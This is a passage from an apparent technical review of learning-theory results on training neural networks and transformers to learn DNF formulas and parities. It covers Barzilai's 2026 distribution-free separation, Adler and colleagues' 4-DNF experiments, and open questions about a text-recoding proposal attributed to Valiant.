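*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) proves that, for some DNF formula and some data distribution, noisy gradient descent on a standard loss needs a number of steps exponential in the cube root of n. This bound roughly matches the running time of Klivans and Servedio's algorithm. The formula's conjunctions may be long, so the result does not rule out fast training on k-DNF formulas with small k.

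A large enough network can represent any DNF formula, using one hidden neuron for each conjunction. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), Daniely and Vardi use this correspondence to extend their hardness result from DNF to two-layer networks, with the number of hidden neurons replacing the number of conjunctions.

Parities can be easy to learn when the examples come from a random walk, where each one differs only slightly from the one before. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) considers this case. The first gradient step can reveal which k attributes matter, leaving an ordinary linear regression. Consecutive passages of a text also resemble one another, but no one has shown that their marks behave like a random walk.

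A positive result for every distribution came in October 2026. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, considers an "or" of m conjunctions, each about its own group of m² yes/no attributes. The learner knows the groups, and the conjunctions can have any length. Barzilai trains a two-layer network in two stages:

1. One gradient step changes the hidden layer. Random noise ensures that a few neurons respond to only a handful of positive examples. After the step, each of these neurons counts how many attribute values in a new case never occurred in its handful.
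2. Ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the output layer, which combines the counts into a prediction.

If a conjunction is true of every example in a handful, any case that violates it has at least one value that none of those examples has, so the count detects the violation. This is like the old method of keeping the conditions that all positive examples share, but the network does it for many handfuls at once.

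Training time is exponential in roughly m^(2/3). Any method that only learns weights for a fixed list of features needs a list whose length is exponential in m. For m = 1,000, the two exponents are about 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This result is the first proof that a network can gain such an advantage under every distribution by learning its own features. But training time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of attributes, m³, and recoded text does not specify which words belong to which conjunction. Barzilai also cautions that the link between statistical queries and the training of real networks is only heuristic, so statistical-query lower bounds do not settle what networks can do.

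### Small networks that learned 4-DNF formulas

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on formulas of the same form as the revenge formula, an "or" of conjunctions with four conditions each and no negations. The formulas had 2 to 64 conjunctions, and the networks had 32 inputs and one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Half of the 20,000 training examples were positive. In each negative example, three of the four conditions of some conjunction held.

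Training errors began to accumulate when the number of conjunctions reached the number of hidden neurons. If the same limit applied to recoded text, the revenge formula alone would need at least 1,140 neurons for each word. A transformer could avoid this limit because it applies the same weights at every position. It could first mark each block that contains both Insulted² and Likes², then check at Sue's block whether any block is marked. There is no proof that training would find this solution, but if it did, that would explain why a network might do much better than the number of conjunctions suggests.

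Adler and colleagues could also read some formulas off the network's weights. When every conjunction joined two attributes and each attribute occurred only once, the two attributes in a pair ended up with similar weights, apart from their signs. Matching each attribute with its most similar partner recovered nearly all the pairs if the network had seen enough examples to predict well. A person could then check the rule itself. Language models are much larger, and their attributes don't come in neat pairs.

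Transformers may have more trouble than these simple networks with complicated patterns. Paren trained both kinds on parities in which half the attributes matter. The transformers tolerated wrong labels better, but they did poorly on longer parities even with much more data, whereas the simple networks kept improving. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could even make the transformers worse, because they learned too slowly to fit them. The comparison is rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and the two kinds used different training settings. But on recoded text, a bias toward simple patterns could lead to shortcuts like BERT's, such as checking that Insulted² and Likes¹ occur somewhere, but not that the friend likes the victim.

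### Evidence about chaining, and the missing test

For chaining between calls, the training data would have to include the intermediate marks. Theory suggests that including them helps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) gives conditions under which a transformer that writes out intermediate results learns functions of a few attributes. With supervised training, it can learn these functions one step at a time.

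The wording of the data also matters. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports on further training of a language model on a mixture of ordinary text and artificial chains of relations. A model that had seen only one template handled that template's order but did poorly when the layout was reversed. Varying the symbols and layouts helped the model combine relations within the systems that the training covered. This supports recoding, since "Bob insulted Joe" and "Joe was insulted by Bob" should receive the same marks. But the order of the blocks would still differ, so a network that relies on order could still fail.

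Valiant presented the proposal on 15 May 2026 in a webinar of the computing society ACM. The abstract on ACM EIGTRUST's *Webinar Speakers* page refers to "certain soundness guarantees" for chaining and mentions no experiments. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the recoding on a language model, a detailed criticism of it or a revised version. The 2008 experiment on news sentences supports chaining between predictions, but it used the older encoding and far less text. The tags in Vompa and Tammet's experiment came from a problem generator and contained no errors, but a program that tags real text will make mistakes. If it gets each fact right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both facts behind Sue's revenge right 81% of the time.
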